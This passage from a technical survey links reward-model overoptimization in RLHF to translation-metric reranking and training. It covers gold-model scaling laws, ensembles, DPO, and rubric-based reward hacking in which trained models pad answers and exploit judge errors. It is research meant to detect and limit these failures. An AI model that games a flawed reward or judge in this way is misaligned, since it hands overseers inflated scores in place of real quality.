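Overoptimization is expensive to measure because it requires many human judgments at many levels of optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* avoided this expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

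They measured the distance from the original model as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. The gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data, with separate values for the two methods. Both curves rise, peak and then fall. The first peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted those for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so optimization could go further before the gold reward fell.

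The researchers interpret the two constants using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. The small model's score rises faster than $a$ alone would predict for the gold reward, and they attribute this difference to regressional effects. They attribute $b$ mainly to extremal effects, since a regressional effect with well-behaved noise can't make the gold reward fall.

Two of their other findings resemble results in translation. Optimization helped a language model with 6 billion parameters less than one with 1.2 billion, much as reranking helped Tan and colleagues' larger translation models less. Both language models peaked at nearly the same divergence. The KL penalty worked like early stopping, because the gold reward at any divergence was the same with or without it. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings, but Garcia-Estrada and colleagues likewise found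 that the penalty barely affected their best checkpoints.

### The divergence of best-of-128

The formula given earlier for the divergence of best-of-$n$ has a short derivation. Let $u$ be the share of the model's possible outputs, weighted by probability, that score lower than a given one. For a single random sample, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ samples, it has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between the two is

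$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With 128 candidates this is $\ln 128 - 127/128$, or about 3.86 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so $d$ is 1.96.

The derivation assumes that no two samples tie. Real translation models often produce the same translation more than once, which lowers the divergence, so 3.86 is an upper limit. The divergence is zero for a model that always produces the same translation. The formula doesn't apply to MBR decoding, where a candidate's score also depends on the rest of the pool. But picking one of 128 samples can't make any translation more than 128 times as probable as before, which limits the divergence to $\ln 128$, or 4.85.

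The distance $d$ grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.10 for 8 to 2.44 for 1,024 and 3.16 for 60,000. Between 8 and 1,024 candidates, the expected maximum $e(n)$ stays close to $1.3\,d$, so the simple best-of-$n$ model, in which quality rises by $r\,e(n)$, predicts an almost straight line when quality is plotted against $d$. The gold curves bend away from that line, so the reward models must have had errors that the best-of-$n$ model leaves out, such as blind spots or heavy-tailed error.

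### Is there such a curve for translation metrics?

The human evaluations of translation described so far supply only some of the data needed to fit the formula. Tan and colleagues had people rate one random sample and the best of 1,024. Because the formula has two unknown constants and is zero at $d = 0$, fitting it would require ratings for at least one more pool size. Kovacs and colleagues also used a single pool size, 128. Across Freitag and colleagues' six sampling settings, BLEURT rose as errors became more frequent, but each setting changed the distribution from which $d$ would be measured. Stiennon and colleagues came much closer to supplying the necessary data for summaries, with human judgments at several strengths of KL penalty.

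The curve for reranking would be hard to measure even with a large budget, because it is nearly flat around its peak. Suppose the true peak is at 128 candidates. The formula then gives 81% of the peak gain with 8 candidates and 94% with 1,024. If the peak gain over a random sample is one MQM point, going from 128 to 1,024 candidates loses only 0.06 points. If the difference between two translations of a segment again has a standard deviation of 4 points, raters would need to judge about 18,000 segments to reduce the standard error to 0.03. Finding no significant decline over a few hundred segments would therefore be very weak evidence that there is none.

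Training can move a model much further, so the decline might be easier to detect during training. Detecting it would still require human ratings at several checkpoints, including some the developer already suspects are bad.

### More data and new reward models

More preference data delays overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't.

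Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much any amount of data can support. In their simplified setting, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward can't exceed

$$s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

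where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit, and more data raises it only slowly.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached was almost linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2$ = 0.992). The fits for $\sqrt{M}$ (0.803) and $M$ (0.571) were worse, but $\log M$ fit almost as well (0.990), so the square root is hard to confirm. The theory also explains a plateau better than a decline, because the reward estimate in their proof makes the best possible use of the data. Maximizing such an estimate never lowers the expected quality, but this isn't guaranteed for a trained network.

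A developer can also collect the preference data in rounds, retraining the reward model on the current model's answers each time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* calculates that splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would add $b\,d \log k$ to the final gold reward, if the constants stay the same and the distances add up. By this formula, going from one round to two adds $0.69\,b\,d$, and going from three to four adds $0.29\,b\,d$. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this approach with a gold model providing the preferences instead of people. Gains shrank after three rounds for most methods, and a little overoptimization remained after four. Keeping the preference data from all earlier rounds worked much better than the alternatives.

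Teams that train a translation model on a public metric normally do only one round of training, without retraining the metric on the model's new outputs. RIVAL retrains its reward model over several rounds, and GPT-4o's rating of its subtitles fell in the third.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO overoptimizes even though it trains directly on preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model score to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven settings for how far the model could move from its starting point. They then used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with those in the dataset.

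For all three methods, GPT-4's preference for the trained model first rose with the divergence and then fell. Models with loose limits often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and the largest one trained with IPO hardly deteriorated. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well.

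Developers may find this kind of overoptimization harder to notice. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between how well a DPO model separated preferred from rejected answers and how good its summaries were. Penalizing length didn't prevent overoptimization, so the models weren't just learning to write more.

Translation models trained on metric-ranked pairs could fail in the same way. In the study where translators ranked CPO below ordinary fine-tuning, CPO was trained on pairs ranked by xCOMET, which also scored CPO above fine-tuning. This fits the pattern, but results from one trained model can't show whether less training would have been better.

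### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data. The models differed only in random initialization and in the order of the examples. The team tried three ways of combining their scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

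$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(R_i - \bar R\big)^2$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean. Suppose all five models give answer A a score of 2, while four give answer B a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 9. The mean prefers B, at 2.6. The lowest score prefers A, and so does the third rule with $\lambda = 0.5$, which gives B −2.5. If all five models gave B a 9, every rule would choose it.

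A 7-billion-parameter gold model again took the place of human raters. To imitate human disagreement, the team also ran a version with 25% of the labels wrong. With up to 12,500 samples, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, while the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three rules improved the final gold reward over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In PPO training, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which removed much of its gain.

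Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, are less optimistic about ensembles. Their ensembles also beat single reward models, and those whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted even with separate pretraining, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles probably handle random label noise unusually well because it leads each model to make somewhat different mistakes, whereas a preference for long answers throughout the human data would affect every member.

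Most COMET metrics use closely related pretrained encoders and are trained on overlapping WMT ratings, so together they resemble the weaker kind of ensemble. A developer who combines metrics should therefore prioritize different pretrained models over a larger number of metrics. Kovacs and colleagues' 14-metric ensemble relied heavily on the COMET family and received worse human ratings, which is consistent with this. Metrics with different encoders may still share errors if they are trained on the same ratings.

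### Rubrics and a panel of judges

In rubric-based training, a language model judges which of a rubric's criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted fraction of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They checked the results with a panel of three models not used in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

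Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. The agreement column gives the share of criteria on which each judge matched the panel's majority before training:

| Training judge | Questions | Agreement before training | New credits rejected by the whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
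| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

So although the judge was right about most criteria in ordinary answers, it was wrong about most of the criteria it newly credited late in training. Part of the increase could come from criteria on which the judge's verdict changes from one check to the next, since these would make up more of the new credits as real progress slows. But on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge also peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

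The typical errors were crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, inferring a claim the answer never made, and accepting a related topic in place of the required one. The strong judge made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

A better judge didn't fix the flaws in the rubrics. On medical questions with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight was for things that an answer should contain, so adding material raised the score. MQM counts only errors, including additions, so a metric trained on MQM ratings should not reward added material in this way. However,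 Liu and colleagues' models still added material when trained on MetricX with only a language check.

The panel's verdict isn't fully independent. OpenAI developed both training judges and one panel member, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule out errors that the panel and the training judges share. The rejection rates are probably too low, since one lenient member can stop the panel from rejecting a credit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar check, with one stronger judge from another model family, and cautions that this judge isn't ground truth. Researchers who check one translation metric with another face the same problem, which they call metric interference.

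### Where the parallel breaks

An RLHF reward model usually scores text without a reference, so it is most like a QE metric. The gold-model curves are therefore a better guide to reranking or training with CometKiwi than to MBR decoding, where an odd candidate must resemble many others to be selected. The curves also start from the average random sample, whereas translation developers usually want to beat greedy decoding.

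Translation is also a much narrower task. A chatbot's reward model has to score code, jokes and refusals, and Gehrmann points out that some of its standards depend on the policies of the company that trains it. A translation has to preserve the meaning of a given source text in a given language, so developers can write simple checks for language and length, and professional raters can apply one protocol to every system. There is also less room for improvement, because greedy output from a strong model is often already close to what raters consider correct.

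Finally, a reward model's score usually has no maximum. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the small models' scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$, which can't continue for a metric like MetricX-24, whose best score is 0. The formulas for the gold reward also fall without limit at large distances, but WMT's version of MQM deducts at most 25 points per segment, the penalty for one too garbled to annotate. A curve measured with MQM would therefore have to level off once most of the output was worthless.
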